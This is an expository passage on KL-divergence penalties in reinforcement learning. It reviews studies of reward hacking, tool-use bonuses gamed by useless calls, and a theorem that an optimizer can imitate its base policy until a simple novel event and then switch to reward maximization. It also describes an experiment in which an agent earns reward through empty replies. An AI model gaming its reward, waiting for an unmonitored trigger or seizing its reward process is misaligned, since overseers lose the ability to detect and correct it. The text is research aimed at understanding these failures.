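In glucose control, action penalties prevented the disaster but left the patient no better off than under the base policy. Occupancy penalties recovered most of the possible improvement. Nearly all of this gain came from comparing states as well as actions, since replacing KL with chi-squared added only 1.3 thousand to the state-action result. But in the gridworld, most of the gain came from using chi-squared. In traffic control, action penalties already did well.

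Each penalty achieved these results with a well-chosen coefficient, but the researchers chose the coefficients by their true reward, which a designer normally can't observe. The choice can matter a great deal. In traffic control, reducing the state-action chi-squared coefficient from 0.00004 to 0.00001 lowered the true reward from −1.15 thousand to −54.35 thousand.

### Why chat is a special case

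The chatbot column has no occupancy results because the action and occupancy penalties are the same for chatbots. Each episode consists of one prompt from a fixed dataset and one response from the model. The policy doesn't influence which prompts it sees, so the occupancy measures can differ only in the responses. If the whole response counts as one action, the two penalties are equal for every f-divergence.

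It also holds for token-by-token KL if the action penalty is the discounted sum. Here the state is the text so far, which only one sequence of tokens can produce, so it records every choice the policy has made. In the random walk, by contrast, many sequences of pushes lead to the same position.

Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two penalties to differ for models that hold long conversations or use tools. Whether they do depends on what counts as a state. If the state is the full transcript, including everything the tools return, each state has only one history, and by the chain rule the KL penalties are equal even when the tools respond at random. They differ if the state is something outside the transcript, such as the contents of a database, because two agents' databases can end up very different after nearly the same commands, or identical after very different ones.

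### The difficulty of measuring occupancy

A program can calculate an action penalty directly from the two policies' probabilities, but it has no such formula for how often each policy reaches a state. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell which policy a state-action pair came from. A perfectly trained discriminator outputs the log ratio of the two occupancies, which the program uses to adjust the reward. This method needs fresh episodes from both policies every round. Because chi-squared divergence depends on the exponential of the discriminator's output, Laidlaw and colleagues also had to clip extreme values to keep training stable.

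Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that the original discriminator received too little training, so the policy still visited state-action pairs that the base policy never reached, where the theorem gives no protection. Further discriminator training greatly reduced these visits. But accuracy may require a lot of data, since their bound on the estimation error shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of samples, and halving the bound takes 16 times as many.

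They also object that the original guarantee is weak in the worst case. Their alternative trains the policy against the least favourable true reward that has correlation r with the proxy. This gives a sharper bound:

true gain ≥ r · proxy gain − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − (proxy gain)²).

In the example with r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 0.9 and a χ² of 1, the guaranteed improvement rises from 0.375 to 0.46 standard deviations. In experiments, the new method had better worst-case rewards than the original and similar true rewards. However, Liu and colleagues calculated worst-case rewards without the episodes that contain state-action pairs the base policy never visits, and in those episodes the worst case has no limit. They reported separately how common such pairs were.

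Knowing the occupancies accurately still leaves a more basic problem. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) compared three policies in each of four gridworlds: a safe one, a hacking one trained on the proxy, and a good one trained on the true reward. They asked whether any penalty coefficient would make proxy reward minus an occupancy penalty highest for the good policy.

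The experiments covered two divergences and two ways of turning learned values into policies in each of the four gridworlds, for a total of 16 combinations. In nine of these, none of the ten training runs had a suitable coefficient. Only one gridworld, under one kind of policy, had a suitable coefficient in every run.

Suppose the safe policy earns a proxy reward of 10 at a KL divergence of 0 from the base policy, the good policy earns 20 at a divergence of 3, and the hack earns 100 at a divergence of 4. No KL coefficient makes the good policy score highest, because the coefficient would have to be below 3.3 for the good policy to beat the safe one and above 80 for it to beat the hack.

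This test is strict because it requires the penalty to select the best policy. A penalized agent might still find a smaller improvement close to the safe policy. The choice of base policy matters too. Both papers used a tomato-watering gridworld, but Laidlaw and colleagues trained their base policy on the true reward and then added 10% random actions, so a much better policy was nearby. Opryshko and colleagues started from a policy trained in a version without the hack, and it had more to learn.

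### Tokens that tools produce

In language-model agents, the transcript mixes the model's own tokens with search results, program output and other text from the environment. Only the model's own tokens count toward the total divergence, so training code masks out the rest. *Can Compact Language Models Search Like Agents?* (2025) gives each generated token a weight of 1 and each retrieved token a weight of 0. Without this mask, the model would learn to generate search results instead of when and how to search.

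Masking mistakes can make training fail. When *Tool-Star* (2025) removed the mask while training a 3-billion-parameter model to use several tools, the reward quickly collapsed to −1. *What Broke & Why* (2026) advises developers to build the mask as they build the transcript and have the program check it.

The mask has to cover the KL penalty as well as the reward term. *AlphaApollo* (2025) gives an objective for such systems in which the mask appears on the probability ratios and the KL penalty is a separate term. Both models assign probabilities to a tool's output even though neither generated it, so an unmasked sum of log ratios would include the difference between their log probabilities for that text. Such a sum isn't a KL divergence and can be negative. If 2,000 retrieved tokens had an average log ratio of −0.01, they would subtract 20 nats and could hide a real divergence of 10 nats.

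### KL penalties in multi-turn agents

Training can improve an agent over a whole episode without making its individual steps consistently better. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) attributes the gains mainly to agents getting better at carrying out long tasks and recovering from errors. Comparing single actions could therefore miss much of what training has changed, whether good or bad.

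The evidence on whether a KL penalty helps such agents is mixed. Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, trained Qwen3 models to play Twenty Questions, with up to 20 turns. They compared training with and without a KL penalty and found no noticeable effect on training dynamics. The comparison tracked success on the training games, so it doesn't show whether the penalty preserved other behaviour. *Reducing Cognitive Overhead in Tool Use via Multi-Small-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also dropped the penalty and reported comparable performance, but its agents made at most one tool call, so divergence had little opportunity to compound.

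By contrast, *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) reports stable training of a tool-using agent with a KL coefficient of 0.1. The average reward rose from 0.6 to 1.1 over 50 training steps, with no degeneration. The paper attributes this stability to the penalty combined with a particular optimizer, so the result doesn't isolate the penalty's effect.

A KL penalty can also block the change that designers want. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Screenshots or Tools?*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to operate a computer for up to 50 steps per task. The model could click through the screen or call software tools, but it rarely called the tools, so the researchers added a bonus for successful calls. The bonus changed the policy only slightly at each step, and the stronger pull of a KL penalty toward the base model cancelled that change.

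They instead penalized divergence from the policy that had generated the current batch, with a coefficient of 0.02. This penalty probably had almost no effect, since they report that the trained and generating policies matched at each update, and a KL penalty has zero gradient when the two policies are equal. Under this setup, the use of spreadsheet tools rose from 3% to 33% within 23 training steps.

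Accuracy on held-out tasks did not improve. Nearly all the calls ran without an error, which was enough to earn the bonus, but many did nothing useful. None of 23 find-and-replace calls using search patterns achieved its purpose, and neither did any of 16 format conversions. The bonus was a proxy for competent tool use. The penalty toward the base model would have prevented a change that brought no measurable benefit. Fan and colleagues also trained without the bonus, varying the penalty's strength and reference policy, and no setting improved accuracy on held-out tasks.

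## Why an imitative base policy constrains less over long horizons

A base policy is usually a model trained to predict what a demonstrator would do, such as the people who wrote its training texts. Its predictions always reflect some uncertainty about how the demonstrator behaves, and they update as an episode goes on. If the tuned policy starts to act strangely, the base policy soon gives a high probability to more of the same. Behaviour that diverges from the demonstrator by many nats per step can therefore diverge from the base policy by only a few nats in total, however long it lasts.

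Cohen and colleagues, who built the hard episode budget described earlier, turned this observation into a theorem. The theorem concerns an idealized imitator, but its proof relies mainly on one simple inequality that holds for any predictor that averages over hypotheses.

### The mixture-weight bound

Take a predictor b that gives weight w to the hypothesis that the demonstrator follows some policy π, and divides the remaining weight among other hypotheses. Its probability for a text y is the weighted average of their probabilities, so it can't be lower than the contribution from π alone:

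b(y) ≥ w · π(y).

The ratio π(y)/b(y) is therefore at most 1/w for every text, and

KL(π ‖ b) ≤ log(1/w).

This bound does not depend on sequence length. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, proves the same inequality for prediction. On every finite sequence, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any hypothesis in it by at most log(1/w), where w is the hypothesis's prior weight.

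For example, suppose a demonstrator takes an action 0.1% of the time, independently at each step. A tuned policy that always takes it diverges from the demonstrator by log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, per step, or about 69,000 nats over 10,000 steps. If the base policy is instead an imitator that assigns nearly all its probability to this 0.1% rate but one in a million to the hypothesis that the demonstrator always takes the action, the tuned policy's total divergence from it can't exceed log 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats. Nearly all of that divergence occurs in the first three steps.

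| Step | Imitator's probability for the action | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 6.91 |
| 2 | 0.2% | 6.22 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 4 | 99.9% | 0.001 |
| All later steps | Nearly 100% | 0.000001 |

Each time the action occurs, the "always" hypothesis becomes 1,000 times more likely relative to its rival. After two occurrences the hypotheses are equally likely, and after four the imitator is almost certain that the action will continue.

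If the training data came from many people, one in a million of whom always took the action, the total divergence from that population would also be 13.8 nats. Those people would exist, whereas an imitator's one-in-a-million weight may reflect only a lack of evidence. The KL penalty is the same in both cases.

### When switching pays

Suppose that π earns g more reward per step than the base policy does, and that training subtracts β for each nat of total divergence. Following π for T steps gains gT and incurs a penalty of at most β · log(1/w). It beats the base policy whenever

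g · T > β · log(1/w).

With β = 0.2 and w equal to one in a million, the right-hand side is 2.76, so a gain of 0.01 per step makes switching worthwhile after 277 steps. If the base policy were the demonstrator itself, the penalty would be 0.2 × 6.9 = 1.38 at every step, and always taking the action would be worthwhile only if it gained more than 1.38 per step, regardless of the horizon.

The change around the threshold is abrupt. The optimal policy multiplies the weight of π by exp(gT/β), so if no other hypothesis yields extra reward, it switches to π in about 2% of 200-step episodes and 77% of 300-step episodes. Making the hypothesis 1,000 times less likely would raise the threshold by only 138 steps. An imitative base policy makes the start of almost any consistent behaviour something like the rare opening move in the earlier example, which added divergence only once but raised the reward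 at every later step.

This gives a mechanism for an intuition from the forum discussion *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base*. One participant suspected that the KL term keeps a model's sentences natural but barely constrains its long-term plans, so well-written paragraphs can still lead up to blatant reward hacking. The total divergence can stay small if a plan takes only a few unlikely sentences to begin and the base policy then continues it fluently. Whether it does depends on how much weight the base policy gives to the plan, and the theorem puts a lower limit on that weight.

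### Programs as hypotheses

A Bayesian mixture is a predictor of the kind just described. It starts with a set of hypotheses ν, each of which gives probabilities for what comes next, and a prior weight w(ν) for each. Its probability for a sequence x is

ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x).

A Bayesian mixture reweights its hypotheses as data arrive, according to how well each one predicted the data. When the data begin with a trusted person's actions, the mixture's predictions for later actions are a Bayesian imitation of that person.

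Cohen and colleagues use a mixture that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. Its hypotheses are all the predictors that a computer program can implement, including those that sometimes fail to produce an output. A program of n bits has a prior weight of 2^−n, so a 20-bit program starts with a weight of about one in a million, and each additional bit halves that weight. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) describes this preference for short programs as a form of Occam's razor.

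The Kolmogorov complexity of a task, written K, is the length of the shortest program that does it. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a list of a million random coin tosses needs a program about as long as the list. For an event E, K(E) is the length of the shortest program that checks whether a history belongs to E. "The agent has just taken its millionth action" is a simple event because the program only has to count actions.

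### The theorem and its proof

Trusted people choose the first actions in one long lifetime, and an agent chooses the rest. The agent maximizes a utility function U while staying close to ξ, a Bayesian mixture that imitates those people. U assigns each complete history a number between 0 and 1, and a policy's value is its expected utility under ξ's predictions of the environment. The KL divergence of the agent's policy from ξ is summed over all remaining steps, for the sequence of observations that makes the total largest.

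Theorem 1 concerns an event E that happens for the first time at step t. For any value v below the best achievable, there is a policy whose value exceeds v and whose total KL from the imitator, from step t to the end, is less than

[d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ(history))] / log 2.

Here d is a constant that doesn't depend on the event, the utility function, or the horizon. The bound also doesn't depend on how the trusted people behaved.

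The proof constructs the hypotheses that an optimizer can exploit:

1. Write a program for a policy π* that searches through possible policies until it finds one with a value above v.
2. Take every program in the mixture and make a modified copy. The copy predicts exactly as the original does until E happens, and from then on it predicts that the demonstrator will follow π*.
3. The copy needs extra code to recognize E, compute U, run the search and know when to stop. Call the extra length Δ bits. Each copy's prior weight is then at least 2^−Δ times that of its original.
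4. Since E has never happened, the original and the copy have made identical predictions so far. No past data can have changed their relative weights.
5. The originals' weights add up to 1, so the copies hold at least 2^−Δ of the total when E happens. All of them now predict π*.

The KL divergence of π* from the imitator is at most log(2^Δ) by the mixture-weight bound, which is Δ · log 2, or 0.693Δ nats, with natural logarithms. The published theorem divides by log 2 where it should multiply, which gives 1.44Δ. This bound is still true, but about twice as loose as the proof allows. If Δ is 100 bits, the proof gives a bound of 69 nats and the published formula gives 144.

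The agent can copy the imitator until a simple unprecedented event occurs, and only then start optimizing. Copying adds no divergence, so the agent still has its whole KL budget when it switches. Checking its behaviour before the event would reveal nothing unusual.

### Why more training data helps slowly

More data makes the imitator more accurate after familiar events. If the demonstrator has been through E many times, the modified copies have made bad predictions and lost most of their weight. But there is always some event that hasn't happened yet, and the bound depends only on how simple that event is. Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest unprecedented event in someone's last month with the simplest one in their second month of life. They also point to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

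By Proposition 2, the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly over time than any computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm of the logarithm of the amount of data. The proof uses only events of the form "step T has arrived". However long the data already are, some later step has a very short description, such as step 10^100.

The proposition overstates the problem for a finite lifetime, since no real agent will reach step 10^100. But restricting the events to an agent's lifetime doesn't help much. Any 1,000 consecutive steps include a multiple of 1,000, and after a trillion steps of data, specifying that multiple takes about 30 bits, plus a little overhead. Ten times as much data adds about 3.3 bits, or 2.3 nats, to the bound. If the imitator can count its steps, the safe budget grows at most roughly with the logarithm of the data.

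### Close to the imitator, far from the demonstrator

Unlike ordinary distances, KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. The tuned policy may therefore not be close to the demonstrator, even if it is close to the imitator and the imitator is close to the demonstrator.

For instance, a demonstrator might never delete files without asking, while an imitator does so with probability 1 in 1,000. The demonstrator's KL divergence from the imitator is only 0.001 nats. If a tuned policy deletes files without asking 10% of the time, its divergence from the imitator is 0.37 nats, but its divergence from the demonstrator is infinite because the demonstrator assigns that action zero probability.

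Training an imitator to predict a demonstrator makes KL(demonstrator ‖ imitator) small. For a Bayesian mixture, the mixture-weight bound caps the total. If the demonstrator's policy has a prior weight of 2^−1,000, this divergence is at most 693 nats over the whole lifetime, or an average of 0.0007 nats per step over a million steps. The same inequality makes the mixture both a good imitator and a weak constraint. The mixture predicts the demonstrator well because it gives some weight to every hypothesis, including wrong ones that an optimizer can exploit.

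An imitator could instead learn by minimizing KL(imitator ‖ demonstrator), the objective that *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) analyses for whole trajectories. This divergence is infinite if the imitator gives any probability to an action the demonstrator never takes, so it would rule out the file-deleting imitator. The triangle inequality still fails for actions the demonstrator takes very rarely. If the demonstrator takes an action with probability e^−1,000 and the imitator takes it with probability one in a million, the imitator is 0.001 nats from the demonstrator. A policy that takes the action 10% of the time is then about 1 nat from the imitator but about 100 nats from the demonstrator.

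Replacing KL with total variation makes the problem worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that when a policy maximizes value within a total variation limit, it raises the probability only of actions that maximize value, even if the base policy is the demonstrator itself. Moving 5% of the probability uses up 0.05 of the limit regardless of which behaviour receives it, so the optimizer moves all of it to the highest-scoring one. If that behaviour is a disaster the demonstrator would never cause, a total variation limit of 0.05 permits it 5% of the time, whereas any finite limit on KL from the demonstrator would forbid it.

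### How large is the bound?

The theorem gives an upper bound on the divergence an optimizer needs, but not a numerical value for that bound. Cohen and colleagues describe d as small, roughly the code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few if statements. If that code and the other terms took 1,000 bits, the bound would be 693 nats. The theorem would then be irrelevant to a budget of 10 or 20 nats per episode, but it would matter for an agent that diverged by 0.01 nats per token over 70,000 tokens, a total of 700 nats.

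The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Changing the language shifts every complexity by at most a constant. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that this is harmless for prediction, because the number of wrong predictions on a computable sequence also changes by at most a constant. It can do more harm to agents. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) constructs languages that make AIXI, an idealized agent based on Solomonoff's mixture, misbehave drastically. In a sufficiently awkward language, d could be so large that it made the theorem useless at any realistic horizon.

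K(U) is small when the agent's observations include its rewards, because U only has to add them up. Most language-model training instead uses a separate reward model, whose scores are not included in the policy's observations. If the reward model has a billion 16-bit parameters, a program that computes its scores could need up to 16 billion bits. The bound would then be very large, although some high-scoring policy might have a much shorter description.

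The last term, K(v · ξ(history)), is the hardest to interpret. The search in step 1 needs a threshold at which to stop, and the algorithm can compute a policy's value only after multiplying it by the probability of the history so far. That probability is tiny, but the threshold can be approximate. Rounding to about eight significant binary digits loses less than 1% of the value, and the rest of the description is the exponent, which takes about 50 bits for a history with a probability of 2^−1,000,000,000,000. So this term can grow with the amount of data, again only logarithmically, though Cohen and colleagues describe their result as independent of it.

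### Is near-maximal reward bad?

If the budget is at least as large as the bound, the best policy within the budget also achieves nearly the maximum value. Whether this is dangerous depends on the reward. Cohen and colleagues assume it is dangerous, citing earlier arguments that strongly optimizing an incomplete objective tends to do harm and that highly rewarded agents tend to seek power. Their main case is an agent that could get the most reward by taking control of the process that issues it.

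The assumption is less plausible for a short task with a reliable check, such as proving a theorem in a proof assistant, where near-maximal reward may just mean correct proofs. A reward can also remain valid where imitation gives no guidance. People can recognize a cure for malaria without knowing how they would have found it, and a strict limit on unfamiliar behaviour would block the cure as well as disasters. These cases are a reason to want better rewards, but they don't restore the protection a KL penalty was supposed to provide when the reward is wrong.

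### Do real networks behave like this?

No computer can run Solomonoff's mixture. Sterkenburg gives the standard argument that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. For any such predictor, one can compute a sequence in which each next bit is one the predictor rates no more likely than the alternative, so the predictor never learns the sequence. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is unrealistic but regard it as a model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning. They argue that problems with the algorithm may also arise in real systems as those systems become more careful and open-minded.

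Evidence on whether neural networks share Solomonoff induction's preference for short programs is mixed. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) cites signs that modern models do, and arguments that language models learn from their context in a roughly Bayesian way. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) finds that keeping a network's weights small, a common part of training, is already a strong prior for algorithmic simplicity. But *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects the comparison, and Sterkenburg criticizes treating Solomonoff's method as an ideal for machine learning.

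Another difference is that the policy in the proof searches through other policies for as long as it takes, which a network with a fixed amount of computation per token can't do. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, mention a mixture restricted to programs that run in linear time. Such a mixture would contain the modified hypotheses only if some fast program earned high reward. A trained policy might be such a program, but its description could take billions of bits. Simple tricks that exploit a faulty reward are a more realistic concern, because they can be both fast and short.

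The network must also be able to detect the event. A chatbot that starts each conversation afresh and has no access to a clock can't condition on the millionth step, but it can still encounter an unfamiliar tool or an unusual kind of request within its context.

The basic mechanism works without a universal mixture, as long as the base policy gives some weight to a persistent pattern and raises that weight once the pattern begins. Pretrained language models tend to continue a text in the way it started, but they may adapt incompletely, in which case the total KL divergence keeps growing. If the probability a network gave to the pattern continuing levelled off at 99.9%, each further step would add about 0.001 nats, or 10 nats over 10,000 steps. That is far more than the ideal imitator would add but tiny next to 69,000 nats. Cohen and colleagues tested this part of the argument in their conversation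 experiment.

### An imitator that asks for help

They propose changing the base policy. The problem arises because a mixture averages over hypotheses, so one wrong hypothesis can raise an action's probability above the demonstrator's. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's pessimistic imitator instead takes a minimum over the hypotheses.

The imitator first ranks the hypotheses by their current weight and keeps a top set. A hypothesis belongs to this set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all hypotheses ranked above it, where α is a small number the designers choose. The imitator then takes each action with the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the top set gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

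Suppose two hypotheses are in the top set. One gives "yes" a probability of 90% and "no" 10%, and the other gives each 50%. The imitator says "yes" 50% of the time, says "no" 10% of the time, and asks for help the other 40%.

As long as the demonstrator's true policy is in the top set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. For any tuned policy π, it follows that

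KL(π ‖ pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(π ‖ demonstrator).

A budget measured from this imitator is therefore at least as strict as the same budget measured from the demonstrator, and anything the demonstrator would never do stays forbidden. The modified hypotheses in the proof of Theorem 1 no longer work, because adding a hypothesis to a minimum can lower a probability but never raise it. Cohen and colleagues summarize the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

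The true policy stays in the top set with high probability. When the data come from the true policy, the expected value of 1 divided by its current weight never rises. By a standard inequality, if the true policy has prior weight w, the probability that its weight ever falls below α is at most α/w. For example, if w is one in a million and α is one in 100 million, the true policy stays in the top set forever with a probability of at least 99%.

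The tuned policy must also be able to ask for help. If the imitator's action probabilities add up to only 0.6 at some step, any policy that always acts diverges from it by at least log(1/0.6), or 0.51 nats, at that step, and by at least 51 nats over a hundred such steps.

### How often it would ask

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the imitator asks less and less often. If A is the number of possible actions, the expected sum of the cubes of its asking probabilities over all time is at most

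A · (24/w + 12) / α³.

With two actions and the values of w and α above, this finite bound is about 5 × 10^31. It is too large to be useful, because the imitator could ask at every step for longer than any real lifetime without exceeding it.

The bound may be far too pessimistic. In a toy example, the imitator chose restaurants for three clients of a travel agency, each of whom would leave if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. There were about half a million hypotheses about the demonstrator, and α was 10^−14. A client needed a recommendation on roughly 12,300 of the 32,768 steps, and the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average. If the hypotheses started with equal weights, the bound would be about 2 × 10^50. No client left in any of 20 runs. But all the hypotheses had the same simple form, and the true one was among them, so the example doesn't show how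 often an imitator of people would ask for help.

Paul Christiano raised a harder case in the forum discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post about the same paper. In his example, an imitator has N hypotheses about a person, only one of them right, and faces N decisions. At each decision, a different hypothesis conflicts with the rest, and acting on the wrong prediction would be catastrophic. The imitator therefore has to ask the person every time, so the number of questions grows in proportion to N, or one over the true hypothesis's weight. For a detailed model of a person, that weight could be so small that asking this many questions would be impractical.

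Cohen accepted that the worst case is at least this bad but thought it unrealistic. Early on, each observation should eliminate a large share of the wrong hypotheses, so their number falls exponentially. The remaining wrong hypotheses predict well until some chosen moment and then predict something harmful. The number of questions then depends on their weight relative to the true hypothesis. Another participant sketched an algorithm for demonstrators who never act at random. If harmful hypotheses have a combined prior weight of at most ε and the true one has at least δ, the algorithm asks roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ questions.

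The disagreement was about the size of ε/δ. Christiano wrote that for models a trillion bits long, it wouldn't be surprising if the intended model needed 100 bits more than a harmful one, which would make the ratio about 2^100, or 10^30. Cohen expected the true hypothesis to be simpler than a harmful one, because the harmful one has to compute the truth and also decide when to depart from it. Christiano replied that a part of a program isn't always simpler than the whole. For example, a short program that generates and runs a longer one can be simpler than the longer one. Nobody in the discussion had a way to measure the ratio.

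The guarantee also requires the demonstrator's true policy to be among the hypotheses, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda consider unrealistic in many settings, and choosing α requires an estimate of that policy's weight. An agent held close to human behaviour may also lack some superhuman abilities. The main drawback is that nobody knows how to build a practical version. The method needs a ranked set of hypotheses with weights, but ordinary training produces a single network. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of networks might be a first step, but they are reluctant to recommend one where mistakes could be catastrophic without a strong argument that it covers every relevant possibility.

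### Using the same uncertainty as a safeguard

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) drops the imitative base policy but keeps the idea of deferring to trusted people. Its agent is also idealized and uses Solomonoff's mixture to predict its environment. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's hypotheses allow rewards as low as −L, for some large L. When the agent's predicted value falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor chooses the action.

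The proof resembles that of Theorem 1 with the sign reversed. When a simple event E happens for the first time, the agent can't rule out the hypothesis that every later reward will be −L. If L is large enough, even a tiny weight on that hypothesis brings the predicted value below −1. Ebtekar and Cohen show that, for some constant C, if L is at least 2^(K(E) + C), the optimizing part of the agent never causes E before a mentor has.

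Protecting against an event with K(E) + C = 100 bits requires an L of about 10^30. The limit on how often the agent defers for safety grows in proportion to L, so protecting against more complex events may mean more interruptions. The agent also treats good and bad novelty alike, which could prevent achievements that its mentors can't match. Like the pessimistic imitator, it has no practical implementation. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent might create a successor without these restrictions, and that a mentor might be unable to stop that successor.

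## An experiment: a fixed budget for a whole conversation

Cohen and colleagues also tested whether a real language model constrains an optimizer as weakly as their theorem suggests. Their 2024 experiment used Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model that much stronger ones have since replaced. They trained an agent to hold a conversation with a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats. The agent used most of its budget to establish a pattern of empty replies, which the base model then continued with little further KL divergence.

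### The teacher and the student

The agent plays a teacher in a written dialogue, and Mixtral plays the student. After each student reply, a small classifier called DistilBERT rates how positive the reply sounds, from 0 to 1, and the agent receives that rating as its reward. The episode ends when the transcript, including the opening lines and the student's replies, reaches 256 tokens.

Mixtral is also the base policy for the teacher's lines. It samples normally in that role, but as the student it runs at a temperature of 0.05, so it almost always picks the most likely next token. Only the teacher's tokens count toward the budget.

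The reward is a plausible proxy, since a cheerful student is some evidence of a good teacher. But the agent's return is the undiscounted sum of the ratings, so it depends on how many replies the student gives as well as how positive they are. An empty reply counts as neutral and earns 0.5.

For example, if an ordinary exchange takes 40 tokens and the student's reply scores 0.9, a 240-token conversation has six replies and earns 5.4. If neither side says anything, an exchange contains only the two speakers' labels and some line breaks. If that takes 8 tokens and an empty reply scores 0.5, the conversation fits 30 exchanges and earns 15. Removing the blank lines between speakers might cut each exchange to 6 tokens, which would allow 40 exchanges and a reward of 20.

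The same arithmetic helps explain why the fixed coefficient that Cohen and colleagues tried first didn't work. If switching to silence takes 10 nats and adds 9.6 to the reward, β has to be close to 1 to discourage the switch. With β that high, a change that raises one reply's score by 0.1 is worthwhile only if it takes less than about 0.1 nats.

### How the policy keeps to its budget

The agent leaves Mixtral's weights unchanged. At each token, it takes as input 12,289 numbers, made up of the activations of Mixtral's last three hidden layers and the fraction of the episode remaining. A single trained layer turns these into an adjustment for each of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Adding the adjustments to Mixtral's scores gives a proposed distribution, a.

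One more output sets how much divergence to allow at this token, as a fraction of the budget that remains. If b is the base distribution, the program searches for the α between 0 and 1 at which the mixture

α · a + (1 − α) · b

has exactly that KL divergence from b. If even the full proposal is too close to the base, α is 1. The agent samples its token from the mixture, and the program subtracts the token's log ratio from the remaining budget.

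At the start of training, the fraction is one sixteenth. An agent that kept to this would use half its budget within about 11 tokens, so the design biases the agent towards using its budget early, before it learns anything about rewards. Training can change the fraction, but because of this initial bias, the timing is weaker evidence for the theory than the resulting behaviour.

The budget is also slightly less strict than it sounds, because the program subtracts the sampled token's log ratio rather than the expected divergence. Suppose the agent has 10 nats left and uses nearly all of them to raise the probability of a one-in-a-million token to 76%. If that token appears, its log ratio is 13.5 nats, which exceeds the budget. If another token appears, its log ratio is negative, so the remaining budget rises to 11.4 nats and the agent can try again. Two attempts would succeed more than 95%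 of the time, whereas a true total of 10 nats would allow at most 80%. Subtracting the expected divergence at each token would close this gap. The overrun can't exceed the log ratio of a single token, so it matters less when the agent spreads its budget over several smaller changes.

### Seven runs

Cohen and colleagues trained the agent with PPO for 6 million steps per run, raising the budget steadily from zero to its final value over the first 3 million. They did three runs with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10. One of the four earned much less reward than the others, and they discarded it as insufficiently optimized. Discarding it is reasonable for studying what a successful optimizer does with 10 nats, but the results then don't show how reliably training finds the strategy.

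With 20 nats, the agent diverged heavily from the base policy at the beginning to establish a pattern of saying nothing. The student fell silent too, and the pattern continued with little further divergence. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, another one-time divergence, which made room for more rewards. The 10-nat budget was too small for the agent to change the spacing or guarantee empty replies, but it still used almost the whole budget to move toward silence, with moderate success.

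The paper shows the share of empty replies and the KL divergence of each reply only in charts. At both budgets, the first few empty replies account for a large part of the total KL divergence, a pattern the theorem's proof relies on.

The student's low temperature probably made the switch easier. After a few blank exchanges, the most likely next line is another blank one, and a student that nearly always picks the most likely token will produce it. Each silent reply makes the teacher's next silence more probable under the base policy, without using any of the agent's KL budget. A human student would eventually ask what was going on, and the agent might have to use more of its budget to stay silent.

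### Comparing the conversations

GPT-3.5-turbo, an old OpenAI model, judged pairs of transcripts from the base model and the two kinds of agent. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which GPT-3.5-turbo chose the policy named first, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Budget 20 against base | 11.3% ± 3.6 | 4.0% ± 2.2 |
| Budget 10 against base | 15.3% ± 4.1 | 29.0% ± 5.1 |
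| Budget 20 against budget 10 | 17.7% ± 4.3 | 14.3% ± 4.0 |

The judge usually preferred the less optimized policy. The intervals imply about 300 pairs per comparison, but those pairs come from only three trained agents at each budget. The intervals therefore reflect how much transcripts vary and give little information about how much the results would change with new training runs. Automated judges are not very reliable for rating teachers in general, but in this case it is easy to tell that a teacher who says nothing is worse.

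It is harder to assess whether a human demonstrator would ever behave this way. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 (about e^10) recorded conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. If they are right, an agent that always does this is more than 10 nats from the process that generated the training data, even though it is within 10 nats of the model that imitates that process.

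This argument is weaker for the agent with the 10-nat budget, because it was silent only some of the time. If it fell into repeated silence in half of its conversations, such conversations would have to make up less than one in 2 billion of the real ones for its KL divergence from them to exceed 10 nats. The training data might also contain more silent dialogues than one would expect, because the web has many blank forms and unfilled templates. In that case, Mixtral would be imitating its data correctly, and the problem would be that the data include things no teacher does. The result is equally bad for someone relying on the KL budget, but the cause in the theorem is the imitator's uncertainty about the demonstrator, and this experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

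Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment also doesn't test the claim that policies with nearly maximal reward tend to be simple. Silence is simple and probably earns close to the most reward possible, but its high reward isn't what makes it simple. If the agent had instead received the average rating per reply, silence would have earned 0.5 and a cheerful conversation 0.9, so the best strategy would have been different. Testing the claim would require giving an agent a task whose best strategy looks complicated and seeing whether it could still reach that strategy within a small budget.

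### Doubling the length

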